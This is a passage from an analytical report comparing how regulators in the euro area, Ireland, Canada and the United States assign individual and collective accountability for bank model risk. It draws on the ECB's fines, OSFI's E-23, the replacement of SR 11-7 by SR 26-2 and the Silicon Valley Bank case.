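Under this rule, executives have to decide whether a model is fit to submit before the supervisor gives an opinion. Without it, they could submit a half-finished model and leave the ECB's inspectors to find the faults. The rule is the ECB's closest equivalent to the annual attestations on internal models that the PRA expects from a senior manager, though the whole leadership is responsible for the application and nobody signs it as a personal guarantee.

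The drawback of this rule is that executives who want to apply on time have a motive to press validators to classify faults as minor. One "material" finding can hold up a project on which the bank has spent years, while a few minor ones may not. Separate reporting lines should help validators resist, but a supervisor might still want to know which findings the bank downgraded shortly before it applied.

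### Why the ECB fines the bank

Article 18 of the 2013 regulation that created ECB supervision lets the ECB fine banks and certain holding companies that intentionally or negligently breach directly applicable EU law. The maximum fine is twice the profit gained or loss avoided because of the breach, where that can be determined, or 10% of the company's annual turnover. The provision, as reproduced by the legal database Better Regulation, does not mention executives or directors.

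In most other cases the ECB has to turn to the national authorities, which it may require to open proceedings under Article 18(5). This route covers individuals who are responsible under national law for a bank's breach, as well as a bank's breaches of national laws that implement EU directives. Many rules on bank governance are in directives, whereas the rules on capital calculations are mostly in the regulation. So if a bank reports the wrong capital figure because its governance was poor, the ECB can fine it for the figure but may have to ask a national authority to deal with the governance.

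In 2023 the ECB fined the Dutch lender de Volksbank €4.47 million over capital requirements, according to the ECB's *Published sanctions and statistics*. In January 2025, at the ECB's request, the Dutch central bank fined de Volksbank €15 million over governance.

In June 2026 the ECB fined Banque Internationale à Luxembourg (BIL) €3.255 million for intentionally not applying its approved internal models to loans already in default (ECB, 2026). The models should have calculated the expected loss on those loans. If a bank's provisions, the money it has already set aside for bad loans, are smaller than the expected loss, it must subtract the difference from its capital. Because BIL did not apply the models as approved, it could not calculate this shortfall accurately, and it overstated its capital for three quarters, from the end of 2023 to the middle of 2024.

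The ECB classed the breach as "severe", the middle of its five categories, and found that it was intentional. Presumably somebody at BIL decided to calculate the loss another way, or knew about it and let it continue, but the ECB did not identify anyone in its announcement. The shareholders bear the cost of the fine, and the bank or the Luxembourg authorities can decide whether to pursue anyone responsible.

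The ECB's list of published sanctions goes back to 2016 and includes its own fines and those that national authorities imposed at its request. Every fine on an individual in the list came from a national authority. The largest set of fines concerned Banca Popolare di Vicenza, an Italian lender. In May 2017 Italy's central bank fined 26 people connected with it a total of €3.6 million, an average of about €139,000 each, for governance failures. The list still shows that decision as under appeal. Three months later the ECB fined the bank itself €11.2 million, but the bank was already in liquidation, so the fine probably had little effect on the people who had run it.

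Individuals in the euro area can still face sanctions. The ECB's *Annual Report on sanctioning activities in the SSM in 2025* (2026) lists 370 sanctioning proceedings handled by the ECB and the national authorities in 2025, of which 55%, or about 200, concerned natural persons. These figures cover every kind of prudential breach, at banks large and small, so they are a poor guide to how often anyone has to answer for a model. But they do show that collective responsibility in the euro area applies mainly to the duty to approve and oversee. A national authority may well fine an individual afterwards if its own law allows.

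### Written duties for each executive

The EU's sixth Capital Requirements Directive, adopted in 2024, brings the euro area closer to the UK's approach. It requires a bank to write an individual statement of the roles and duties of each executive member of its management body, each senior manager and each key function holder (such as the head of internal audit). The bank must also map these duties, showing reporting lines and lines of responsibility, and give the documents to its supervisor on request. Member states had until 10 January 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most of it was to apply from the following day.

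The statements look much like the British ones, but their legal consequences are less certain. A UK senior manager whose bank breaks the rules faces a statutory test of whether they took reasonable steps. The directive's provision on statements contains no such test. Under that provision, the supervisor knows whom to ask, but whether that person can be punished depends on other provisions and national law. Chief risk officers at banks in Madrid and Helsinki could therefore face different penalties even if their banks' statements were nearly identical.

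Banks are also waiting for more detail. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that promotes consistent banking supervision across member states, has been revising its guidelines on internal governance to reflect the directive, but had not finished by June 2026. The ECB plans to publish a report of good practices on governance in the first quarter of 2027, after the EBA's guidelines are final. This report will replace a draft guide on governance and risk culture.

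Ireland had already gone further on its own. Its Senior Executive Accountability Regime, based on a 2023 Act, has applied to banks, insurers and some investment firms since July 2024, and to their non-executive directors since July 2025. It closely resembles the UK's regime, with statements of responsibilities, a map of who manages what, and a legal duty on senior people to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas they run. Large Irish banks are therefore subject to both the ECB, which expects their executives to approve internal models collectively, and the Central Bank of Ireland, which can hold an individual executive to account when something goes wrong in their part of the bank.

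So a country can have both arrangements, and EU law does not prevent personal accountability. The Irish example also weakens the argument from company law, because Irish boards also decide collectively, yet legislators still found a way to examine what each member did.

### Canada's new guideline

OSFI published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline makes senior management responsible for how the institution manages model risk and for reporting to the board. Unlike the PRA, it does not ask for an executive to take overall responsibility. A model's owner and its independent reviewer may each be a unit, and its approver may be a unit or a committee. A Canadian bank could therefore meet the guideline with a model that one department owns, another checks and a committee approves, without assigning an individual to any of the three roles.

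OSFI leaves much of this to the institution. When respondents asked whether a bank's head office had to perform validation, OSFI dropped the term "home office" and said each institution should specify which units or individuals are responsible for reviews. Institutions may also decide which stages of a model's life require approval, though OSFI wants approval before any change takes effect and after each periodic review. The frequency and depth of reviews depend on the risk rating the institution gives the model.

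OSFI was less flexible with institutions that buy models, and they can't pass responsibility for a model to the company that built it. Some asked what to do when suppliers refuse to provide adequate documentation, and others wanted a grace period for validating a supplier's updates after they go live. OSFI made no allowance for unwilling suppliers and granted no grace period, although an institution may adopt a policy that allows limited use of a model before its validation is complete.

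The biggest change from the 2017 version of E-23 is its scope, which has grown from deposit-taking institutions to every federally regulated financial institution, including insurers and the branches of foreign banks. The new guideline applies to all their models, including those that use machine learning. Respondents thought the definition of a model was too broad, but OSFI deliberately kept it broad. Institutions only have to list the models that carry some risk. E-23 therefore covers a Canadian lender that uses the standard capital formula and approves loans with a complicated model, while the PRA's principles do not cover its British equivalent.

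OSFI first proposed giving institutions 12 months to prepare. Respondents said that was too short and asked for three years, and OSFI gave them about 20 months. It noted that many institutions had already started on the work after seeing the draft.

### OSFI's proposal for senior leaders

Four months after it published E-23, OSFI proposed to do more to hold senior leaders accountable. Its *Consultative document on a proposed senior leader regime* (2026) covers accountability in general, of which model risk would be one part. OSFI cites governance cases in Canada, the failures of several banks abroad and new risks from technology as reasons for the proposal. After studying the regimes in the UK, Ireland, Australia and Singapore, it chose what it calls a "scaled and moderated approach".

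The proposal defines senior leaders to include every board member, anyone who reports directly to the board or the chief executive, and the heads of oversight functions and business platforms. It would therefore cover ordinary non-executive directors, whom the UK's list of senior management functions leaves out.

Each institution would write an "accountability framework" that maps each senior leader's responsibilities, the committees, the procedures for escalating problems and the arrangements for challenge. Senior leaders would regularly attest to their roles and responsibilities, particularly on appointment. The institution would also have to link their pay to how well it is governed, and set out how it deals with lapses, including by disciplinary measures. The board would approve the framework and send it to OSFI every year. The chair might also have to attest annually that the institution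 follows the framework and that all senior leaders remain suitable.

OSFI intends to let institutions make appointments without its approval. It would receive their assessments and maps, possibly on a standard form. The UK's plan to let banks make some appointments by notifying the regulator would bring its approach closer to Canada's.

A chief risk officer who attests to a list of responsibilities confirms only that the list is right, not that the models work. The attestation is still useful because it prevents the officer from claiming later that model risk was a colleague's job. The proposal is for guidance, so it could not create a new fine or a statutory test of reasonable steps. Federal law already allows directors and senior officers to be disqualified or removed on grounds such as competence, experience or conduct. Lesser consequences would come mostly from the institution, through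 pay and discipline.

OSFI says the regime would promote collective governance while maintaining individual accountability. The two aims are compatible if the map assigns specific duties to individual executives. For example, a board can approve a model collectively while the map shows which executive had to bring the validators' objections to the meeting. A map that only lists five executives as sharing responsibility for model risk adds nothing to E-23.

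OSFI allowed nine months for responses, until 31 October 2026. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the responses will inform final guidance. One reason OSFI gave for allowing so much time was that it had postponed its consultation on a wider guideline about corporate governance and accountability. In January it had said it expected to establish the regime in the coming year.

### The mortgage model in Frankfurt, Dublin and Toronto

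Suppose the bank in the invented case were in Frankfurt, with the same capital shortfall and dismissed warning, and its figures were in euros. The ECB would normally supervise it directly, because its €40 billion of mortgages alone exceed the threshold of €30 billion in total assets.

The ECB would first examine the bank's structure. The credit risk control unit is supposed to deal with the validators' findings and must be independent of the people who make the loans, so the lending business should not have been able to close the warning on its own. The ECB would also ask what the executives had received. The warning was in the bank's records for a year, so at least one annual overview of validation results should have reached both senior management and the management body. If the overview mentioned the problem, every executive who received it would have to explain their response. If the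 problem was left out as too minor, the ECB would want to know how the bank decides what is minor and whether the executives had ever asked about this.

A fine on the bank would be possible but not certain. The Frankfurt bank used its model exactly as the ECB had approved it, whereas BIL failed to apply its approved models. The bank could fairly point out that the ECB had examined the model too. The ECB would probably argue that the bank had broken the rule requiring representative data, because the model's records came only from years of rising house prices. The ECB would not have to show intent. In February 2026 the ECB (2026) fined J.P. Morgan SE, the American bank's European arm, a total of €12.18 million for two reporting breaches it attributed to serious negligence. In one, the bank had applied too low a risk weight to some corporate loans for 15 quarters, and its internal controls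 had not caught the error promptly.

The ECB would not fine the chief risk officer in Frankfurt, but it could require the German authorities to open proceedings. The officer's statement of duties would help those authorities decide whether reporting validators' warnings was the officer's job. The chair of the board risk committee is less exposed than in the UK. The chair is a non-executive and so is not part of the management body as the guide uses the term, and the directive does not require an individual statement for the chair. The model owner would need a statement only if the post counts as senior management or a key function.

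If the bank were in Dublin, the ECB would ask the same questions about the model. The Central Bank of Ireland could also consider whether the chief risk officer had taken reasonable steps, and the arguments would resemble those in the British version of the case. The Irish regime would also cover the chair.

If the events took place in Toronto after May 2027 and the validator found the problem during a periodic review, OSFI would expect a new approval afterwards to confirm that the model was still fit for purpose. That decision would belong to the approver, so the model owner's team could not properly settle the matter by itself. But the approver may be a committee and the owner a unit, so OSFI could find minutes that show no discussion of the warning and a department in which nobody remembers closing it. OSFI could criticise the bank's controls and senior management's oversight of them.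 Whether it could identify the person who should have taken the warning to the committee would depend on how the bank had assigned the work.

OSFI's proposed regime would make that easier. The chief risk officer would be a senior leader, and so would the head of mortgages if that business counts as a platform or its head reports to the chief executive. The map would have to show how a validator's objection moves up the bank and who is responsible at each step. If OSFI adopts the annual attestation, the chair would also have assured OSFI that the bank follows its accountability framework. OSFI could then ask the chair how a business line came to close a validator's objection, even though the warning never reached the board.

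## The United States: the bank decides who is responsible

US regulators now ask banks to write down less about who is responsible for what, while Canada and the euro area are asking for more. From 2011 to April 2026, the US guidance on models gave duties to the board and senior management, but the guidance that replaced it mentions neither. US regulators can still fine or ban individual bankers for misconduct under general banking law, but that law does not require a bank to put anyone in charge of models beforehand.

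### What regulators asked for in 2011

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued their first comprehensive guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017, mainly for banks with assets of at least $1 billion.

In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC placed the governance of model risk "at the highest level", with the board and senior management. They called the board "ultimately responsible" but expected it to delegate running the framework. The board or its delegates were to approve the bank's model risk policies and review them every year. The board also had to keep model risk within its tolerance and order changes where appropriate. Internal auditors were to report their findings on models to the board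 or its delegate.

Senior management had a longer list of duties:

- setting policies and procedures, and ensuring that staff followed them
- assigning competent staff
- overseeing the development of models and their introduction into use
- evaluating the models' results
- ensuring effective challenge
- reviewing the findings of validators and internal auditors
- fixing problems promptly
- reporting regularly to the board on significant model risk and on compliance with policy

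In 2023 the PRA gave most of these duties to a named executive, whereas the US regulators had given them to the executives as a group.

At lower levels of the bank, the model owner had "ultimate accountability" for a model's use and performance, within the limits of the bank's policies. Control staff were to have authority to restrict a model's use. The bank's inventory was to list the people responsible for developing and validating each model, so an examiner could identify them. The guidance did not, however, require one person to answer for the whole framework.

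SR 11-7 was not legally binding, but a reader might not have realised this. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that SR 11-7 included no statement that it was unenforceable and referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations".

### Separating directors from managers

Federal Reserve guidance also gave boards and executives overlapping duties in areas other than models. The Federal Reserve (2017) proposed to separate its expectations for directors from its expectations for senior management, and it completed the change in February 2021. The Federal Reserve (2021) reviewed 27 of its older supervisory letters, some of which did not clearly distinguish the two roles. It revised twelve, retired nine and kept six.

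The Federal Reserve's new guidance for boards, *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness*, applied to bank holding companies with assets of $100 billion or more. Under the guidance, an effective board does five things: it sets the bank's strategy and risk appetite, tells executives what information it needs, holds them accountable, protects the independence of the risk and audit functions, and maintains a capable membership. The guidance left out most daily and operational decisions because they belong to management.

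This division makes sense for models. A director who attends a meeting every month or two can't usefully check a formula for predicting defaults, but can ask why the bank has exceeded a risk limit for a year. The Federal Reserve specifically wanted risk committees to inquire into persistent breaches of limits, so the board kept a role under the 2021 guidance, though a narrower one.

### What changed in 2026

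On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. They removed most of the material about who does what.

| Subject | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| The top of the bank | The board is "ultimately responsible"; senior management runs the framework | No mention of the board of directors or senior management |
| Policies | The board or its delegates approve them and review them annually | "Clear policies", with no approver or timetable |
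| Individual models | The model owner has "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" | The bank identifies "the individual(s) responsible for key activities" |
| Stopping a model | Control staff should have authority to restrict its use | People who challenge a model should have the standing to bring about change |
| Internal audit | Reports findings to the board or its delegate | Evaluates the bank's practices, with no stated recipient |
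| Model inventory | Includes the names of people responsible for development and validation | Includes enough information to understand the risks |
| Departing from the guidance | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | "Will not result in supervisory criticism" |

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still want "well-defined accountability", and they say a bank should identify the people responsible for activities such as development, validation and monitoring. The text allows a bank to put its chief risk officer in charge of the whole framework, or to divide the work among three department heads who answer to different executives.

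SR 26-2 is mainly for banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, although the agencies say it may be relevant to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. It still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that scores mortgage applicants, but not a generative chatbot that summarises their files. The bank is supposed to decide on controls for the chatbot through its general risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change, says the agencies plan to ask for information "in the near future" about how banks use AI, including both excluded types.

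### The case for leaving it to the bank

The agencies' first reason is that banks differ. In the covering letter to its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve says practices "appropriately vary" with a bank's risks and its use of models. A regional lender with a few dozen models may do well with one experienced manager, while a global bank may need several committees. This only partly explains the change, because banks were already supposed to adapt SR 11-7's advice to their size and complexity. It explains why the agencies wanted less detail, but not why they removed the board from the guidance altogether, since banks of every size have one.

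Formal structure is arguably a poor guide to the quality of a bank's model risk work. The agencies say in SR 26-2 that good validation depends on rigorous review, not on how the bank organises its risk function. A bank can have an annual policy approval and complete model inventories and committee minutes even though nobody examines the model closely. Examiners may even encourage this if they concentrate on paperwork because it is easier to check. In testimony to a House committee after Silicon Valley Bank failed, a witness complained that bank examination had come to resemble management consulting, and wanted examiners to concentrate on the core financial risks that bring banks down (*JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision*, 2023).

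The agencies also argue on legal grounds that regulators who want to impose a duty should adopt a rule through the proper procedure, which normally includes public consultation, rather than put the duty in guidance that banks are afraid to ignore. The Federal Reserve had already adopted a general rule on the status of guidance, *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), and SR 26-2 applies it to models. Some banks do seem to have mistaken guidance for a requirement, since in 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that its model guidance did not require them to validate their models every year.

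### The case against

Someone at each bank still has to decide who is responsible, usually an executive who may prefer a vague answer. An examiner who found that no one was reporting model problems to the board could once cite SR 11-7, which called for such reports. SR 26-2 does not call for them, and even if it did, the examiner could not criticise the bank for departing from it. The legal argument would also be stronger if the agencies had proposed a binding rule to replace the duties they removed. They issued SR 26-2, like SR 11-7, without consulting the public first.

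The most relevant evidence is the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, published three years before SR 26-2. In the review's *Key Takeaways*, the Federal Reserve said its earlier policies had put more emphasis on reducing the burden on banks and had raised the burden of proof on supervisors. In some cases this made staff slower to act and reluctant to escalate problems. SR 26-2 goes in the same direction as those policies. But the bank failed while SR 11-7 was in force, so its failure is also evidence that assigning duties to the board and senior management on paper does not ensure that they carry them out.

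### A higher threshold for criticism

SR 26-2 still lets regulators act over violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices". Four months later, two of the three agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, narrowed what counts as such a practice. Their binding rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), defines the phrase for the first time. It took effect on 2 November 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

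A practice now has to be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if it continues, be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The OCC (2026) explains that financial harm means losses or other damage to areas such as capital, earnings or liquidity.

Similar limits apply to a "matter requiring attention", the formal notice by which examiners tell a bank to fix a problem. Examiners can issue one for a violation of banking law, but otherwise need to show material harm or a risk of it. The FDIC has also dropped its "matters requiring board attention", according to Morgan Lewis' *OCC, FDIC Finalize New Bank Supervision Standards* (2026), so another routine mention of the board is gone. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards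 through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

FDIC chairman Travis Hill said the rule turns examiners' attention to fundamental risks and "away from banks' processes for managing those risks" (PYMNTS, *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC*). Model risk management is mostly such a process, and its failure may not cause the bank a loss until much later.

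### What regulators can do to individuals

Regulators get their main powers over individual bankers from section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which lets them fine a bank's directors, officers and employees, remove them from their posts or ban them from banking. To remove or ban someone, a regulator must prove misconduct, such as a violation of law, an unsafe or unsound practice or a breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act carefully and loyally for the bank). It must also show that the misconduct had a consequence, such as a loss to the bank, potential harm to depositors or a gain for the individual, and that the person was dishonest or showed a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. A violation of law can be enough for the lowest tier of fine, but a fine for an unsafe practice requires at least recklessness.

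The August rule does not change the agencies' standards for actions against individuals, according to Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine 'Unsafe or Unsound Practices' and Raise Bar for MRAs*.

When a bank fails, the FDIC can also take over its legal claims and sue former directors and officers for the losses. US law can therefore be harsh on individuals, but a US regulator usually starts with the damage and has to work out who caused it. The PRA instead starts with a document showing who was responsible and asks whether that person took reasonable steps.

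### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its deposits grew from about $50 billion in 2018 to almost $200 billion in 2021, and more than 90% of them were above the limit for deposit insurance. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds with very low fixed interest rates. Such bonds lose value when rates rise because buyers can get a better return elsewhere.

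Banks use models to measure this danger. One measure, economic value of equity (EVE), is the estimated value of everything the bank owns minus the value of everything it owes. The model estimates how far EVE would fall if interest rates rose by, say, two percentage points. This estimate depends heavily on how long depositors will leave their money. Deposits that pay little interest and stay for years are worth more to a bank when rates are high, and the model subtracts this gain from the losses on the bonds.

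Suppose a bank has $100 of bonds and $90 of deposits, so its equity is $10. The value of a bond or deposit falls by roughly its duration (approximately the average wait for the money, in years) multiplied by the rise in rates. If the bonds have a duration of six years, a two-point rise cuts their value by 12%, or $12. If the deposits have a duration of two years, the value of what the bank owes falls by 4%, or $3.60. Equity therefore drops by $8.40, or 84%. If the assumed duration of the deposits is five years instead, their value falls by $9 and equity drops by only $3, or 30%. The new assumption may bring the bank within its limit, even though its bonds and depositors are the same.

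According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review, SVB had exceeded its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers responded to the breach by changing the model's assumption about the duration of deposits. The Federal Reserve called the new assumption "counterintuitive", and it is hard to see why depositors would keep their money at SVB for longer just as other places began to pay them more. As in the London Whale case, a new calculation made a breach smaller while the positions stayed the same. Over the same period the bank removed hedges that would have paid out if rates rose.

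SVB treated its liquidity model in much the same way. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own stress test of whether it could meet withdrawals. Managers arranged more funding, though slowly and incompletely, and switched to less conservative assumptions.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities, at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion, and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when the California regulator closed the bank.

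The Federal Reserve blamed SVB's board and management first. Executives had not given the full board adequate information, and they did not properly highlight the liquidity problem in their updates until November 2022. But the board had set risk measures that revealed little about the bank's weaknesses, put short-term profit ahead of risk management, and not held executives to account. SVB linked senior managers' pay to earnings and returns on its shares, with no measure of risk, so an executive who reduced the interest-rate risk would probably have earned less.

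SVB also had no chief risk officer, the executive the PRA would normally expect to answer for models, from April 2022, the month of the change in assumptions, until December. A committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the risk function in the meantime. A binding federal rule requires a bank of this size to have a chief risk officer, but supervisors decided not to cite a violation because SVB was trying to fill the post, according to the review's chapter on *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

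The Federal Reserve also criticised its own staff. Its supervisors found weaknesses in SVB's management of interest-rate risk in each annual examination from 2020 to 2022, but did not issue a formal finding. In May 2022 they told SVB that its board's oversight, risk management programme and internal audit were ineffective. They waited until November to issue a finding that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable, and the bank failed four months later with 31 supervisory findings still open.

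### Who has answered for SVB

In January 2025 the FDIC sued former SVB executives and directors, according to the docket in Law360's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as Receiver for Silicon Valley Bank v. Becker* (2025). The defendants include the former chief executive, Gregory Becker, the former chief financial officer, Daniel Beck, and more than a dozen others. They asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Noël Wise ruled in October 2025 that they must face it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025). The suit was still pending at the end of August 2026.

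A related case has gone further. It began when the FDIC blocked about $2 billion that SVB's holding company had on deposit when regulators closed the bank. The trust that succeeded the company took over the claim, and in May 2025 the two sides fixed it at $1.71 billion, subject to the FDIC's defences. The FDIC argued that it owed nothing because the holding company shared responsibility for mismanaging the bank. To decide the claim, the court had to examine what the executives had done, although they would not have to pay.

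The trial opened in late June 2026. The FDIC said executives had "gambled" with depositors' money, while the trust accused regulators of using hindsight to second-guess reasonable decisions (Sanneh, 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*). Beck conceded on the first day that the bank had taken sustained "excessive risks" by its own definition (Law360, *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*).

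Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled for the FDIC on 28 August. Legge summarises the 206-page opinion in *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust's $1.71B Deposit*. The judge found that Beck, the treasurer and other officers had breached their duties to the bank. They had kept buying long-term bonds even though they knew that the bank was over its limits and that the purchases would push it further over. They had also never produced the risk-reduction plan that the bank's own policy required. The judge accepted an estimate that the bank lost at least $4.52 billion as a result.

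The officers said they had doubted the accuracy of the model behind the limits. Supervisors also came to distrust SVB's interest-rate modelling, so the claim was not absurd. But a manager who doubts a model's warning should repair the model or reduce the risk until someone has checked it. The officers kept buying, and the judge dismissed their doubts as "unfounded" and a pretext. The decision suggests that a flawed model will not excuse an executive who used its flaws as a reason to ignore it.

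Under California law, the "business judgment rule" protects directors who make an honest decision that turns out badly. In February 2026 Freeman ruled that it did not cover the officers, so the court could judge their conduct by the lower standard of ordinary negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026). She later added that officers do not gain this protection just because directors took part in a decision. SR 11-7 placed ultimate responsibility with the board, but in court the officers who made the decisions were more exposed to liability than the directors.

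The judge did criticise the people who were supposed to oversee the officers. She found that Becker, the board committees responsible for finance, risk and pay, and the former chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, knew of the continuing breaches and failed to challenge management effectively. Izurieta had "virtually abdicated" her role. The pay committee had encouraged the risk-taking, and Beck's cash bonus for 2021, about $1.4 million, was his largest ever.

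The ruling cancels the trust's $1.71 billion claim, so those who hoped to recover money from the failed holding company bear the loss. The trust can appeal. When the judge ruled, a separate appeal was still pending over whether the FDIC could use these defences after the company's bankruptcy. The judgment does not order any of the officers to pay, but the FDIC's direct suit against them could lead to such an order.

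### The mortgage model in the United States

Suppose the bank in the invented case were American, with the same figures in dollars and permission to use its own model to calculate capital. Its $40 billion of mortgages alone would put it above the $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2.

Under the 2011 guidance, the bank's handling of the validator's warning would have been clearly unsatisfactory. Control staff were supposed to tell senior management about problems validators found, with a plan to correct them. Instead, the model owner's team closed the warning, and it never appeared in the monthly report. An examiner who read the file a month later could have criticised the bank for this without proving the model was wrong. If the executives were slow to respond, the examiner could have gone to the board, which was ultimately responsible. The chief risk officer would have had to explain the reporting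 system, but as a member of senior management, not as the person in charge of the framework.

Under the 2026 guidance, the bank should still treat the model as important, because the agencies generally regard models that serve regulatory requirements as riskier. It should also have identified the people responsible for validation and monitoring, and dealt with conflicts of interest between them and the developers. But the guidance does not cover who may close a validator's objection or which executive should hear about it. The bank had not settled these two points in its own policies, as a careful bank would have, and the examiner could not criticise it merely for departing from the guidance.

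The examiner would need to show a violation of law or, under the August rule, a practice likely to cause material financial harm. A $400 million shortfall might well qualify, and it would probably break the capital rules too. But nobody had calculated the shortfall when the validator logged the warning, and the bank took another year to discover it. During that year the examiner could easily have seen that the process was faulty, but would have had to redo much of the validator's work to prove that the fault was likely to cause material harm.

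US regulators would struggle to penalise the chief risk officer personally. The officer never saw the warning, so it would be hard to prove recklessness or a wilful disregard for the bank's safety. In Britain, the PRA would only have to show that the officer had failed to take reasonable steps. Whoever closed the warning is more likely to be penalised, particularly if emails showed that the team understood the problem and wanted to avoid a higher capital requirement. An honest misjudgement would probably not be enough for a ban. The chair of the board risk committee is unlikely to be penalised, because the chair received no warning and has no duties under SR 26-2.

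All of this assumes the bank survives. If a recession had begun during those 18 months and the bank had failed, the FDIC could have sued its officers for the losses, and in California it might have needed to prove only ordinary negligence.

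## Does a penalty on a person deter more than a penalty on the bank?

The British system depends on the idea that executives take more care when they can be penalised personally, and many practitioners believe this. A regulatory specialist quoted by GRIP, a compliance news service, says a board "nods off" when it hears about fines on companies but sits up when directors could be fined or disqualified themselves. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when personal penalties should make executives more careful. It is much less certain whether British or American bankers face a large enough chance of a penalty for it to matter.

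### When a fine on the bank is enough

A bank that has to pay for its failures has a reason to prevent them, and it can give its staff the same reason through bonuses, promotions and dismissals. If it does this well, a separate penalty on the executive adds little. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, examined what happens when an employer cannot punish its staff enough. A dismissed employee can often find another job, and an employer that sues can recover only the assets it can find. The state can usually collect more, because it can threaten to jail someone who does not pay.

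In their example, an employee may cause an accident that does $500,000 of harm. The chance is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care, which requires effort equivalent to $2,000. Care is worthwhile because it cuts the expected harm by $15,000. The employer has to pay for all the harm, so it sets the harshest penalty it can, which is to withhold the employee's whole wage of about $32,300 after an accident. But carelessness raises the chance of losing that wage by only three percentage points, an average loss of about $970. That is less than the $2,000 of effort, so the employee chooses to be careless.

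Suppose the state can fine the employee a further $100,000. The wage rises to about $33,300 to compensate for this risk, so the employee stands to lose $133,300. Three percentage points of that is $4,000, so the employee takes care. The employer pays about $1,000 more in expected wages because of the fine, but its total cost per unit falls from $50,000 to $38,000. A larger fine on the employer would generally not have achieved this, because the employer was already punishing carelessness as hard as it could.

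Other employers could punish their executives but choose not to. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) mainly studied how to penalise companies for their employees' deliberate wrongdoing, and mostly assumed that a company tries to maximise its profits. But they conceded that managers of publicly held companies bear much of the burden of prevention without directly bearing the company's liability. An executive who delays a profitable model takes the blame, while the shareholders pay any fine years later. Silicon Valley Bank, which tied pay to earnings and not to risk, is an extreme case.

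Arlen and Kraakman prefer high penalties on companies to penalties on individuals alone, with reductions for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find. Few employees can pay for the harm a large company can do, and the company can often find the culprit more cheaply than the state can. If a company pays the same penalty whatever it does, it may decide not to look for misconduct, since an internal investigation can produce the evidence against it. A bank has a similar reason to avoid a validation that might uncover an expensive error.

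### A condition for fixing a weak model

The argument fits into a short formula. An executive who cares only about money will fix a weak model if

d × (sF + qL) > c

where

- d is the fall in the chance of failure that the fix would bring
- F is the fine on the bank after a failure
- s is the share of that fine that reaches the executive's own pay
- q is the chance that the executive receives a personal penalty after a failure
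- L is what the executive would lose from that penalty, including future earnings as well as any fine
- c is the private cost of the fix to the executive, such as a smaller bonus if a launch is late

As an invented example, suppose the fix cuts the chance of failure by five percentage points (d = 0.05). The bank's fine would be £50 million, and a thousandth of that, £50,000, would come out of the executive's pay. A personal penalty would cost the executive £3 million, mostly in lost earnings. With no personal liability, the executive's incentive to fix the model is 0.05 × £50,000, or £2,500. If one failure in fifty leads to a personal penalty (q = 0.02), the incentive is 0.05 × (£50,000 + £60,000), or £5,500. If one in five does (q = 0.2), it is 0.05 × (£50,000 + £600,000), or £32,500.

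If fixing the model would cost the executive £20,000 in bonus, the executive fixes it only when q is 0.2. But the bank could create the same £32,500 incentive without the regulator by taking 1.3% of the fine out of the executive's pay instead of 0.1%. To reach that figure by raising the bank's fine alone, a regulator would have to impose £650 million. So personal liability is a substitute for pay that depends properly on risk, and it is most useful where a bank's board has not arranged such pay.

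In the formula, a tenfold rise in q has the same effect as a tenfold rise in L, but people probably respond more to the rise in q. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that a likely small fine deters more than an unlikely large one with the same average cost. Regulators who want to influence executives should therefore care more about how often they bring cases than about the size of the largest fine. No penalty will prevent a failure, however, if the person who faces the penalty could have done nothing about the failure. For a board chair who never hears of the model, d is close to zero.

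### How often senior managers are penalised

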